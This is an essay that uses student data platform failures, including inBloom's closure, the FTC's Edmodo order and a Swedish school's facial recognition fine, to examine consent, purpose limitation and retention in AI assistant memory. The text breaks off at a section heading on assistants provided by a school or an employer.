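# What student data platform failures teach about memory and personalization in AI assistants

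## Student data systems, assistant memory and the terms needed to compare them

Student data systems are the software that schools, universities and education ministries use to keep records about students. Assistant memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps and uses in later conversations. Both collect information about a person over months or years, and that information affects what the person receives. Schools have had such systems for about two decades, long enough for several to fail publicly and leave court papers, regulators' decisions and press investigations. Assistants with memory have existed for only a few years, and much less has been documented about them.

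In an invented example, to get less homework, a sixteen-year-old named Owen tells his maths tutor that he has been sleeping four hours a night. Some months later, the information has reached his football coach, who drops him from the team; an insurer, which quotes him a higher premium; and an advertiser, which shows him ads for sleeping tablets. The tutor could be a teacher who types a note into the school's software, or a chatbot that stores the note itself.

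### What schools keep and what assistants keep

A student information system is a database of student records with tools for searching and reporting. Vincent-Lancrin and González-Sancho, analysts at the OECD, list the usual contents: enrolment, attendance, study path, special programmes, family background, entitlement to benefits such as free meals and, increasingly, test results. Of the 29 countries and jurisdictions they compared, 19 had a national system, and in three federal countries most states or provinces ran their own. A permanent identifier, usually assigned when a child first registers at a school, links each year's entries into a single history. Estonia uses the national identity number, so officials can easily link school records to other government files. French law requires a different identifier in each sector to make such links harder.

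Governments used these systems for statistics at the time, according to the OECD's *System wide approaches are needed to leverage the potential of digital education* (2023). Vincent-Lancrin and González-Sancho think the systems could also provide up-to-date information to help personalise teaching. That would change the systems' purpose, though openly. They also use the name "student information system" only for systems that a state or region runs, while many schools use it for their own local records. The wider usage is more practical because the two kinds of system hold much of the same data. Both would have fields for Owen's absences and falling marks, but probably not for his four hours of sleep.

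A learning platform is software that students use to receive work, hand it in and see their results. Vincent-Lancrin (2023), in *Learning management systems and other digital tools for system and institutional management*, calls it a learning management system. At a minimum, it holds names, addresses, parents' contact details, classes, absences, grades and disciplinary matters. Many platforms add lessons, quizzes and messages between students and teachers, and most offer dashboards, which show student data as charts. Owen's remark could well be stored on such a platform, in a message to his teacher that records when he sent it.

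Learning analytics is the practice of collecting and analysing data about students to understand, predict or change how they learn. The data include the traces that students leave "with every click" in a digital textbook or platform (Young, 2024, *How Are New AI Tools Changing 'Learning Analytics'?*). In 2011, the field's scholarly society defined its subject as the measurement, collection, analysis and reporting of data about learners and their contexts, with the aim of understanding and optimising learning. *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (Manly, Divjak and colleagues, 2026) replaced that definition after more than a year of consultation. The new one covers the "collection, analysis, interpretation and communication of data about learners and their learning", and adds that the results should be insights somebody can act on. Usable data now include sensor readings of bodily signs of learning,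 students' accounts of their emotions, and what students type to chatbots, so the field could include a study of Owen's sleep.

An AI assistant's memory is text about the user, stored by the application around the language model. When the user sends a new message, the application picks out whatever stored text seems relevant and gives it to the model with the message. The model itself almost never changes when a user tells it something, as *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains. The stored text may be a saved memory, which is a single note written during a conversation, or a synthesised memory, which is a summary that a background process builds from many past conversations. If Owen asks for a training plan in March, for example, the application may retrieve the note about sleep from January, and the model then gives him a lighter plan. This stored text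 is separate from what the model learns in training. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can look into a memory feature and remove things from it, but nobody can readily do this with a model's internal parameters.

### Terms from law and from privacy theory

A profile is the set of facts and inferences a system holds about a person. An inferred trait is a characteristic the system attributes to a person who did not state it. Owen told the system that he sleeps four hours. If it adds "anxious" or "unreliable" to his profile, those are inferred traits, and they may harm him more than the fact did.

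Privacy law covers inferences about people as well as the information they provide. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as health, reliability and behaviour. In 2017, European regulators noted in draft guidance that profiling creates "new" personal data that the people concerned never provided, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Californian privacy law also treats an inference as personal information when a company uses it to profile a consumer, according to Loomba and Leong. They use an example to show how easily an inference can be wrong. A user with a gluten allergy asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend, and the memory system wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy.

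Two rules in Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* matter most for the comparison. Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires personal data to be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and "not further processed in a ...". Public-interest archiving, research and statistics count as compatible, so a ministry may include Owen in its statistics on tired pupils, but an insurer may not simply take over the school's note to set his premium. Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Owen's tutor needs to know that he should get shorter exercises this month but probably does not need to keep the reason, although a platform might still infer it from when he logs in.

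Parts of this text may change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that European governments agreed a negotiating position on amendments in October 2026. The position does not change the definition of personal data. A paper from the Council of the EU proposes treating scientific research as a compatible purpose without any further test.

Both rules judge a use of data by a purpose that the organisation itself wrote down. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy instead means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, was writing about surveillance in public, including shop loyalty cards and closed-circuit cameras, where theories of privacy based on secrecy are of little help. Nissenbaum (2013), in *Contextual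 Integrity*, later described exposure and loss of control as secondary to the problem of inappropriate flow.

An information flow is described by five things, which *Privacy and Paternalism* (Creel and Dixit, 2022) applies to a case close to Owen's. One student writes to another at 8 p.m. on a Saturday, and monitoring software flags the message as a possible sign of depression. The subject is the student and the student's mental health, and the sender is the same student. The only recipient used to be a friend, but the software company and perhaps parents, the school or the police now receive the information too. The information type is a private message with its time and place. The transmission principle, meaning the terms on which information moves, was that nobody else was listening, until the software changed that. In Creel and Dixit's view the change violates the old norm, but the theory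 allows that a new flow may be better than the old one if it serves justice, autonomy or the goals of the setting. Owen's coach might try that defence, since exhausted players get hurt, but it is hard to see how the advertiser could.

Some evidence suggests that people judge data sharing by who receives the data and on what terms. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind on who should read sensitive documents aloud. Sixty per cent of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human if it neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 per cent of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if the images went to a technology company.

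However, the theory depends on settled norms, and people have not talked to assistants with memory for long enough to settle any. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants, and found them applying two sets of norms to the same disclosure. Those who pictured a patient listener that would not judge them reached the opposite conclusion from those who pictured a company holding data. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common either view is, but they show that this setting may not have a single set of norms.

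Purpose limitation and contextual integrity can also conflict, as an example from KC and colleagues shows. A cancer survivor, who has the right under national law to withhold an old diagnosis from insurers, tells a chatbot about a fear of relapse. Later the same chatbot helps with an insurance questionnaire and drafts answers that leave out the cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups. The insurer sees only these answers, and its software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The chatbot company had declared "personalised assistance" as its purpose, and using old notes to fill in a form fits that purpose. KC and colleagues consider each step lawful, even though information shared for comfort has raised the applicant's premium. Owen's note could reach his insurer in the same way, without a leak or sale of data. The example is a legal argument about what could happen under European rules,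 and KC and colleagues do not report a real case.

### Five questions for every case

With these terms in hand, the same five questions can go to a school database and to a chatbot.

1. Who chose the data and the purpose? Owen chose to mention his sleep. He did not choose whether the software has a box for "wellbeing concerns", or who reads the box.
2. Could the person refuse without loss? The GDPR defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the first of those words is in doubt under a power asymmetry, a relation in which one side can impose costs on the other for refusing.
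3. What did the system infer beyond what the person gave? For Owen this is the step from "tired" to "unreliable". An inference about his health may also count as special-category data, which European law protects more strictly.
4. What else did anyone use the data for? The coach, the insurer and the advertiser all belong here, though they differ a good deal in how far they stand from a maths lesson.
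5. What remained afterwards? Article 5 also limits how long an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people. Practice can be looser: Creel and Dixit cite a 2016 study by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, of 118 education services and apps, of which 78 kept data after students had graduated.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The main objection to this comparison is that school is compulsory. The law requires Owen to attend, and Vincent-Lancrin notes that attendance records matter partly because they help enforce that duty. University is formally voluntary, but the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2022), a think tank, found that students are mostly unaware of learning analytics and cannot opt out of their university's technology. An adult who uses an assistant has usually chosen it, types in the sensitive information themselves, and can stop using it.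 Two of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed had cut their use substantially, and a third deliberately kept it small.

Users also benefit from what they tell an assistant. A blind person who mentions a screen reader once can get every later answer in a suitable format, and Taheri and colleagues' interviewees valued not having to repeat themselves. School records benefit pupils less directly. They consist largely of other people's judgements, such as grades and disciplinary entries, and the school has the authority to act on them, for example by making a pupil repeat a year. Chatbots lack that authority, so school system failures that resulted from it may have little relevance to assistants.

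However, a user who chooses a product does not necessarily choose what it keeps. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of about 180,000 real conversations, describes automated memory as turning passing medical questions into permanent profile traits without asking the user to confirm them. A user who types such a question discloses information to the assistant but does not ask it to save that information. The insurance example does not depend on compulsion either, because the survivor had switched the memory feature on.

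People can have less protection when they use a service by choice. *Learner Privacy In Moocs And Virtual Education* (2018) examines voluntary online courses that companies offer directly to learners. The providers present themselves as educators but are not bound by the rules and norms that apply to schools. An assistant that helps a teenager with algebra at home is in much the same position.

The objection that pupils are compelled to use school systems is strong, but it applies mainly to who chose the system and who could refuse it. A pupil's inability to refuse is poor evidence about an adult who can close an account. How a person came to use a system matters much less to what it infers, who reuses the data and how long the data last, so the school cases are more likely to be relevant on those points.

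The two settings are also starting to overlap. Mutlu Cukurova of University College London told Young that developers can improve an AI tutor's replies by giving it a record of the topics a student has mastered. In a talk that Young quotes, Shane Dawson of the University of South Australia asked who holds the power once a teacher hands a child a tablet and an app on it makes the recommendation. If the school Owen has to attend assigns him a chatbot that remembers him, compulsion no longer separates the two cases.

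## inBloom: a shared student database closed by public opposition

inBloom was an American non-profit organisation that built an online platform, also called inBloom, for storing school records. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave it about $100 million. It launched publicly in February 2013 with nine states as partners, whose schools had more than 11 million students, and in April 2014 it announced that it would close. State education departments and school districts had signed up on behalf of their pupils, and most of them left after parents objected.

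Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan (2017) give the fullest account in *The Legacy of inBloom*, a study for the New York research institute Data & Society. They interviewed 18 people between October 2015 and December 2016, finding some of them through earlier interviewees. Most had worked for inBloom, technology companies or school authorities. Only one, Leonie Haimson of the New York campaign group Class Size Matters, had led the opposition. The study is better evidence of what insiders thought went wrong than of what parents thought. McCormick had been a product manager at a firm with a $31 million contract for New York's education data portal. Data & Society had funding from Microsoft and, in the past, from the Gates Foundation, though it says that no funder influenced the work.

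### What the platform stored and who controlled it

School districts kept their records on paper and in programs that did not work together. inBloom offered one encrypted online store with a standard format, so that a teacher could see a pupil's records in one place and learning software from different companies could use them. An invitation to a parents' meeting that Haimson organised listed the types of data involved as names, addresses, photos, test scores, grades, race, economic status, and detailed disciplinary, health and special education records. New York City's teachers' union referred to 400 categories of data.

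inBloom's customers, which were states, districts and schools, decided who could see the data. Its chief product officer, Sharren Bates, said that staff could look at records only when a customer receiving technical support directed them to (Kamisar, 2014, *InBloom Sputters Amid Concerns About Privacy of Student Data*). Bates also said that inBloom did no analysis of its own, so any inferences about a pupil would have come from the software that schools connected to it.

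Parents had no part in these decisions, and sometimes the local district didn't either. The superintendent of Pearl River, a district in New York, asked inBloom to delete the records of the district's 2,700 students. inBloom refused because its agreement was with the state, and it considered deletion the state's decision.

The purpose of collecting so much data was to personalize teaching. In a speech in March 2013, Bill Gates compared personalized teaching to Yoda training Luke Skywalker in *Star Wars*. When Luke is confused, Yoda explains the point differently, and when he is bored, Yoda finds a relevant example. A human tutor notices confusion by watching the pupil, but software can only respond to what somebody has recorded, so its supporters wanted detailed, continuous data on how each pupil was doing.

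There was little evidence that inBloom's approach would work. The project's web page on personalized learning cited a single study, by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, in which students taught in small tutoring groups learned more than those in classes of 30. The study supports tutoring but does not show that a database can replace a tutor. New York City had already spent more than $80 million on an earlier data system, ARIS, and a city audit in 2012 found that the education department had no effective way to tell whether the system improved student performance.

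### How inBloom lost its partners

inBloom's purpose was never narrow. In 2011, a Gates Foundation official described the project in a blog post as a "huge app store" for teachers with features like those of Netflix and Facebook. The post did not contain the words "data" or "privacy". Supporters also presented it as a common data standard, a way to compare results across states, and a market where small software companies could compete with the big publishers. A purpose this broad rules out very little, and parents could not work out from it what companies would be allowed to do with their children's records.

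No one could say clearly what a pupil would gain, either. Tom Dunn, then communications director of New York's education department, kept asking what the system would mean for a particular teacher, principal or parent, because he needed examples to use in public. He told Bulger and colleagues that he never got a sufficient answer. Olga Garcia-Kaplan, a New York parent who works in data science and came to support inBloom, also struggled to get her questions answered.

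When parents asked about privacy, officials often replied that inBloom complied with FERPA, the federal law on student records. They were probably right. FERPA generally requires a parent's written permission before a school releases a child's records, but it has exceptions, and amendments had widened the term "school officials" to include vendors and contractors. Parents who asked who had agreed to this were in effect told that the law did not require their agreement. To many opponents, such answers confirmed that inBloom was secretive and condescending.

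In New York, inBloom's use of student data was legal, but the people affected were not willing to accept it. A group of parents sued to stop the state from sharing data with inBloom, and a judge dismissed the case in February 2014. The following month, the legislature passed a budget that barred the state from sharing identifiable student data with providers like inBloom.

By then most of the other partners had left. Louisiana withdrew in April 2013, after conflicting reports about whether districts had sent pupils' social security numbers through inBloom, and the state then removed its data. According to reports in May, Delaware, Georgia and Kentucky would not take part. North Carolina's only pilot district dropped out in August, and Colorado's pilot district, Jefferson County, did so in November. Illinois made participation optional. In New York, about 40 districts had asked to leave by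 the end of 2013, although they risked losing federal grants that the state had tied to taking part.

The collapse was smaller than the count of nine states suggests. Delaware, Georgia and Kentucky had only been observers and never made concrete plans, according to Kamisar. Chicago's school system left because it could manage its data without outside help.

Bulger and colleagues put much of the blame on poor communication, but Jefferson County doesn't fit that explanation well. The district made videos, trained teachers and had union officers speak for the project, yet it withdrew after an election changed the majority on the school board. Its former superintendent, Cynthia Stevenson, thought it should have spent a year on community meetings first. Perhaps that would have worked, but people had other reasons for distrust. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government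 surveillance, and the retailer Target lost data on some 70 million customers. The company that first designed the platform belonged to News Corp, whose British newspapers were implicated in a phone-hacking scandal. Many opponents were also fighting new curriculum standards and teacher evaluations. With so much happening at once, we cannot conclude that a better explanation would have saved inBloom, or that privacy concerns alone closed it.

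### Whether the opposition was reasonable

Haimson feared that companies would obtain the data to develop and sell products, and that such a large database would attract hackers. She told Kamisar that leaked records of discipline or disability could damage a child's future. She also worried about authorised use, because a teacher who knows that a child has been in trouble may treat that child differently.

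Defenders replied that selling the data was illegal and that nobody planned to do it. Rob Curtin of Microsoft said inBloom offered better security and more control over access than most districts had. Some interviewees likened the opposition to anti-vaccination activism. Steven Hodas, who had worked for New York City's education department, thought people were treating an uncertain risk like a minefield.

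The comparison with vaccines is poor because vaccines have been tested in trials, whereas inBloom could not point to a pupil who had learned more because of it. Haimson objected to the comparison in Herold's (2017) report on reactions to the study, *Autopsy of inBloom Sparks Old Debates About Sharing Student Data*. She and other opponents wanted evidence of better learning before any large-scale sharing. Monica Bulger told Herold that failing to understand something is not a reason to stop it. That is fair in general, but here the people asking for the data had not explained it.

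The claim about security may well be true, though it rests on the judgement of people in the industry. Encryption keeps out thieves, but it does not help a parent who objects to the state's choice of recipients or a superintendent who wants the records deleted. In the language of contextual integrity, parents were objecting to a new recipient and to terms they had not agreed to, and better security would not have changed either.

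inBloom's defenders have the stronger argument about the fear that it would sell student data, since its rules did not let it hand out data on its own. The fear of hackers looks reasonable in hindsight. In December 2021, intruders stole the records of millions of students from Illuminate Education, a company that stored data for many districts. But that theft also shows that closing inBloom did not stop companies from building large stores of student data.

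Some of Bulger and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that users willingly share their location with Google Maps because they can see what they get for it. AI assistants have the same advantage over inBloom. But a company that answers complaints about other uses of the data by citing its terms of service would repeat inBloom's mistake.

### Closed systems and new state laws

After inBloom closed, schools kept buying data systems, but they adopted them piecemeal from separate companies, and the products were mostly closed and proprietary. Bulger and colleagues think inBloom's openness had exposed it to attack, whereas private companies can experiment out of public view. inBloom's opponents had asked for transparency, but the products that replaced it were usually less transparent.

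State lawmakers also reacted. By early 2017 they had introduced more than 400 bills on student data privacy. The best known is California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), which the governor signed in September 2014 and which took effect in January 2016. It passed unanimously despite "forceful pushback" from technology organisations, according to Education Week's *Privacy & Security News in Brief* (2014). inBloom was probably one of several causes of the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1159* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, attributes the law to reports about how companies used student information and to a gap in FERPA, which binds schools but not the companies that supply them.

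The California Legislature's *SB 1177* (2014), which created SOPIPA, bars a company whose product is mainly for schools from targeting advertising with information gained through that product, selling a student's information, or building a profile of a student for anything other than school purposes. The company may disclose identifiable information only in listed cases, such as to a contractor who agrees to strict limits. The bans have no exception for consent, so a company cannot avoid them by getting a parent to agree. Parents therefore don't have to read the small print or make a choice that they may not be free to make.

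SOPIPA still allows many ordinary uses of student data, expressly including adaptive learning, and companies may use the data to improve their products. If Owen's message about his four hours of sleep were on a Californian school platform, the company could use it to set him shorter exercises but could not sell it to an insurer or use it to advertise sleeping tablets. Whether the company could show it to the coach is less clear, because "school purposes" include administration and collaboration between students and staff. If Owen had told a general chatbot at home, SOPIPA would not have applied, because it exempts services for a general audience.

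SOPIPA would probably have allowed inBloom too. It bans the sale of student data, which critics feared, but it lets a company store detailed records for schools and pass them on for school purposes. It requires deletion when a school or district asks, but only of data under that school's or district's control, and inBloom and Pearl River disagreed about who controlled the data.

Other states followed California, including two of inBloom's former partners. Illinois's *105 ILCS 85/10* and North Carolina's *GS 115C-401.2* repeat California's bans on targeted advertising and profiles almost word for word.

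California's law, since renamed KOPIPA, led to only one public enforcement action in a decade, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026). That case was against Illuminate, which agreed in November 2025 to pay $5.1 million to California, Connecticut and New York. Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025) notes that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. California accused it of breaking the law's security rules, not the bans on advertising, profiles and sale. The bans may have deterred companies, but no public case shows how well they work.

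In September 2026, California rewrote the law. The new text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), forbids companies to train generative AI on pupils' identifiable information, or to collect information about their immigration status, sexual health, sexual orientation or gender identity. Companies may keep data only as long as the original purpose reasonably requires, and pupils can sue if a violation actually harms them. The exemption for general services now covers only those that were not designed or marketed for schools. The law may therefore cover a general chatbot sold to schools but not the same chatbot on a teenager's own phone.

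### What became of the industry pledge

The industry's own response was the Student Privacy Pledge, which the Future of Privacy Forum and a software trade association launched in 2014. Companies that signed made about a dozen public commitments on how they would collect, keep, use and share student data. Signing was voluntary, but regulators could treat a signatory's broken promise as deception. Nearly 500 companies had signed by the time the pledge ended, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge*.

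The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected in 2016 that loopholes kept the pledge from protecting student data. The Forum revised the pledge in 2020, but Ferrari (2021) wrote for the EFF in *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge* that the new version still gave schools and families "false assurance".

The Forum first removed a company from the list in August 2022, when it dropped Illuminate, as THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) reported. The data had already been stolen by then, but the removal still had some use because the Forum referred the company to federal and state authorities. The California Attorney General's complaint, *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc*, later noted that Illuminate had advertised that it had signed the pledge while promising good security. The Forum also removed PowerSchool, a large supplier of student record systems,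 after a breach there.

The Forum retired the pledge on 25 April 2025. It said that more than 40 states now had student privacy laws, which apply whether or not a company has signed anything and often demand more than the pledge did. John Verdi, a senior vice president at the Forum, also told Mollenkamp (2025), in *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*, that the pledge was not designed for the problems AI raises. The pledge still binds companies that signed it, but only for data they collected while they were signatories.

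## Edmodo and a Swedish school's cameras: consent where refusing is hard

Unlike California's ban on targeted advertising to pupils, federal law relies on parents' consent. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, companies that run online services for children must tell parents what they collect and get their permission before collecting anything from a child under 13. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, brought a case against Edmodo, a learning platform that had left it to teachers to inform parents and get their permission. Four years earlier, a Swedish regulator had fined a school board even though it had obtained families' permission.

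### How Edmodo left consent to teachers

Edmodo gave teachers an online classroom with assignments, quizzes, gradebooks and private messages. Schools could buy a subscription, but any teacher could open a free account without asking the school and invite pupils to join. Pupils entered their names and email addresses, and the platform automatically collected device details, internet addresses and approximate locations. Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used it in 2020, according to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed on the FTC's behalf.

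A teacher who signed up for the free version of Edmodo saw a line of small print about the terms of service and privacy policy, but did not have to open either. A paragraph near the bottom of the second page of the terms made schools and teachers "solely responsible for complying with COPPA". They had to get written consent from every parent, keep the forms and hand them over if Edmodo asked. The paragraph offered a sample permission slip and more information about the law, but the links to them did not exist.

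The U.S. Department of Justice called this clause nonsensical because COPPA also sets security and retention rules that a teacher cannot carry out for a company. Teachers could not handle consent properly either, because Edmodo had not clearly told them what it did with the data. Some schools wrongly assured parents that the platform had no advertisements, and Edmodo did not check whether schools were asking parents for consent.

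Edmodo's free version carried advertisements from at least 2018 until September 2022. They were contextual, which normally means they match the page, not the reader's history. To deliver them, Edmodo and its advertising partners collected identifiers from pupils' devices. The U.S. Department of Justice called the advertisements "targeted" in a press announcement, but the complaint does not allege that Edmodo selected them using pupils' marks or messages.

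Edmodo also had no policy for deleting data until March 2020. By then it held about 36 million student accounts, only one million of which were active that year. It then began deleting accounts after two years without activity. The department objected to this policy too, because Edmodo had not shown why it needed the data for two more years.

### Why a school can agree to lessons but not to advertisements

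COPPA requires consent from parents. In a statement accompanying its 1999 rules, the FTC said a school may consent as the parents' agent or pass the company's request to parents and collect their answers.

Someone acting for another person can agree only to what that person has entrusted to them. Parents entrust a school with their child's education, so the school can approve software that stores homework, provided the software company has explained what it will collect. Parents have not asked the school to decide whether advertising companies may collect data from a seven-year-old's tablet, so the software company has to ask the parents for that permission.

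A school that accepts advertisements also has its own interest in agreeing, because it gets a free product in exchange for its pupils' data. That makes it a poor judge on the parents' behalf, though the complaint does not rely on this argument.

The settlement's definition of an educational purpose clearly rules out advertising but is less clear about profiles. The definition, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), covers any use related to a child's education, including administration. It excludes commercial purposes unrelated to the service the school requested, "such as advertising or building user profiles". Software that adapts its exercises to each pupil has to build some profile of them, and the definition presumably allows this if the profile serves the lessons. It is harder to say whether a company could use the same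 profile to develop a product for other customers.

### What the order required

Edmodo accepted the order without admitting or denying the allegations. The order set a penalty of $6 million but suspended it because the company could not pay. Edmodo had also stopped operating in the United States during the investigation, so the order had little immediate effect on American pupils. It mattered mainly as a warning to other companies. The FTC said this was the first time it had alleged an unfair practice in a company's dealings with schools. No court tested that theory because the two sides settled.

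The order gave Edmodo 60 days to destroy data from accounts for which it could not obtain proper permission. It also gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from data it had collected from children without permission. Without the second requirement, a company could delete the records and keep much of their value in a model. The complaint does not describe any such model, so Edmodo may have had none to delete.

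If Edmodo returned to American schools, it would have to publish a retention schedule and normally delete pupils' data within a year of a school's contract ending. It could not require a child to give more information than was reasonably needed to take part in an activity. This last rule was also a first for an FTC order. It matters because even if Edmodo had asked parents directly, they would have found it hard to refuse once the whole class was using the platform.

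### A camera at the classroom door

The Swedish school did ask for consent. In the northern town of Skellefteå, the board responsible for upper secondary schools tried out facial recognition on 22 pupils for three weeks. A camera filmed them as they entered a classroom, and software compared the pictures with stored images of their faces. The board estimated that taking attendance by hand used ten minutes of every lesson, and that the cameras could save the school 17,280 hours a year.

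The board took some care with the trial. It kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cupboard, explained the project to guardians and obtained their explicit approval. Pupils could stay out of the trial or leave at any time, and teachers would then record their attendance in the usual way.

The regulator, then called Datainspektionen and now IMY, nevertheless fined the board 200,000 kronor, about 20,000 euros, in August 2019. It was the first fine the authority had issued, according to IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019).

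The full decision, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), relies on a passage in the GDPR's preamble under which consent should not be the legal basis for using data where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. Datainspektionen reasoned that pupils depend on their school for grades, study grants and education, and therefore for their chances of later work or study. A Swedish upper secondary school also normally has to tell guardians about unexplained absence the same day, and it reports truancy to the agency that handles study grants.

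Datainspektionen left open that schools could rely on consent for some purposes, citing a government inquiry that considered it suitable for some school photographs, such as those for an electronic school directory. A pupil loses very little by being left out of the directory, but one marked absent may have to explain it to a parent and could lose money.

The board would probably have lost even if the consent had been valid. Datainspektionen also found the cameras out of proportion to their purpose, because the school could check attendance in less intrusive ways. Facial data that identify a person are special-category data, and no Swedish law expressly allowed schools to use them for attendance. The board had not made a proper impact assessment either. It had decided that the risks needed no special assessment, partly because guardians had consented.

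An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the fine in 2021 and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). The school side could still appeal to a higher court. A similar project in France put facial recognition gates at two high schools, in Marseille and Nice. The students had also consented, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Protecting Children’s Digital Rights in Schools*, but the French regulator found the project unlawful too. *In the EU, facial recognition in schools gets an F in data*, by the campaign group Access Now, adds that the suppliers did not initially charge the schools and stood to gain test subjects for their products.

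### The argument against consent

Datainspektionen's reasoning about consent would apply to far more than cameras. Its premises and conclusion are roughly these:

1. Consent justifies a use of data only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, has a real alternative and suffers no penalty for refusing.
2. People who depend on an organisation for something important cannot count on a real alternative, or on refusing without a penalty.
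3. Pupils depend on their school in this way.
4. Therefore a pupil's consent, or a parent's, cannot justify the school's use of the data.

The claim about dependence is the most open to dispute. Pupils in Skellefteå did have an alternative, and the decision contains no example of a pupil who suffered for choosing it and no evidence from families that they felt pressure. Datainspektionen inferred the pressure from the relationship between pupil and school.

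I think this inference is reasonable only because a pupil may feel pressure to agree, worried that refusing would annoy a teacher, even if the teacher would not have minded.

The school also can't easily prove that refusing is safe, and a regulator could hardly investigate every family's state of mind. But the rule also disregards sincere consent, such as that of a pupil who would rather walk past a camera than answer a roll call.

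The example of the photographs suggests a narrower and better claim, that consent is most doubtful when an organisation asks for data in connection with the power it holds over the person. European data protection authorities take a similar view in their 2020 guidelines on consent. They think workers can rarely refuse an employer freely, but they accept consent to filming in an office if anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. So a person who depends on an organisation can still give valid consent if the organisation makes it easy to refuse without serious consequences.

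### What students do when a university asks

Consent ought to work better for university students than for schoolchildren, because university students are adults who chose to enrol. In *Disparities in Students’ Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) emailed 4,000 University of Michigan students to ask whether they would hypothetically share their data for learning analytics. Half received a question about opting in and half received one about opting out. Only 272 students (6.8 per cent) clicked an answer, and 72.4 per cent of those agreed to share.

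So few students answered that the default would have determined whether the university had data on almost all of them. In the opt-in group, 101 of 2,000 students agreed, so if the university had treated silence as refusal, it would have had data on about 5 per cent. In the opt-out group, 47 of 2,000 refused, so if it had treated silence as agreement, it would have kept data on about 98 per cent. Many of the silent students may never have opened the email, so their silence is weak evidence of what they wanted.

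The wording may also have affected those who answered. Of these, 78.3 per cent agreed in the opt-in group and 67.1 per cent in the opt-out group. Li and colleagues treat this gap as chance and report a p-value of 0.39, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 39 per cent of the time if wording made no difference. However, the standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.04 on their published counts. In 2019, an earlier study led by Li found that wording did affect consent.

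Even a single question confused at least one Michigan student, who took "yes" to mean joining when it meant leaving. *FATE in MMLA* (2024) reports interviews with 14 students about a study that had recorded a class simulation with wearable equipment. Eleven preferred the study's opt-out arrangement, mainly because it took less effort, and three preferred to opt in. One of the eleven would probably not have taken part if the study had required opting in. Another did not understand the difference between the simulation and the research until just before putting on the equipment, so the right to opt out offered that student little protection before then.

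The evidence on pressure is weaker. Michigan students who trusted the university more were more likely to agree, which fits the idea that people consider what an institution might do with their data. But only 25 of the students in that analysis had refused, and the choice was hypothetical, so refusing had no consequences. Neither study ran the better test, which would compare how often students refuse when their teacher can see the answer and when the teacher cannot.

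*Data sharing in learning analytics* (2025) reports that students treated data about how they learn differently from data about their results, and that their attitudes shifted after group discussion. A consent box that a student ticks once at enrolment cannot reflect such changes. Jones, in *Learning analytics and higher education*, proposes consent mechanisms to protect students' privacy and autonomy. These would work best for uses that a student can decline without losing a grade or a service.

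### When refusals distort the data

Some researchers worry that letting students opt out can harm them. If one group opts out more often than others, a model built from the remaining data may predict that group's difficulties less accurately, and students in that group may miss help they need. One of the Michigan researchers argued in Inside Higher Ed that a rush to offer opt-outs may be hurting students rather than protecting them.

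The Michigan figures support this worry for opt-in systems but hardly at all for opt-out systems. Only 28 Black students answered the email, against an expected 47, while white students were more likely to answer. Among those who answered, the researchers found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how many agreed. An opt-in system, which treats silence as refusal, would have given the university data on 2.5 per cent of the Black students it emailed and 6.4 per cent of the white students. If silence had counted as agreement, as it does in an opt-out system, the university would have lost 1.6 per cent of the Black students and 2.4 per cent of the white students, though these numbers are small.

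Florian Schaub, another of the researchers, thinks students should keep the choice. He told the University of Michigan School of Information that universities should adjust their models carefully and involve students in setting clear policies. Even collecting everyone's data would not guarantee a complete picture, because people can stay in a system and share less. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) mentions this possibility but leaves measuring it to future research. If Owen knew his coach could read the maths platform, he might stop mentioning his sleep.

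The worry about distorted data is a reason to include people, but it does not make their consent any freer. Refusing puts students at a disadvantage if those who opt out get no early warning when they fall behind. A university that considers the data essential would do better to say so, rely on a legal ground other than consent, and accept strict limits on how it uses the data.

### Assistants from a school or an employer

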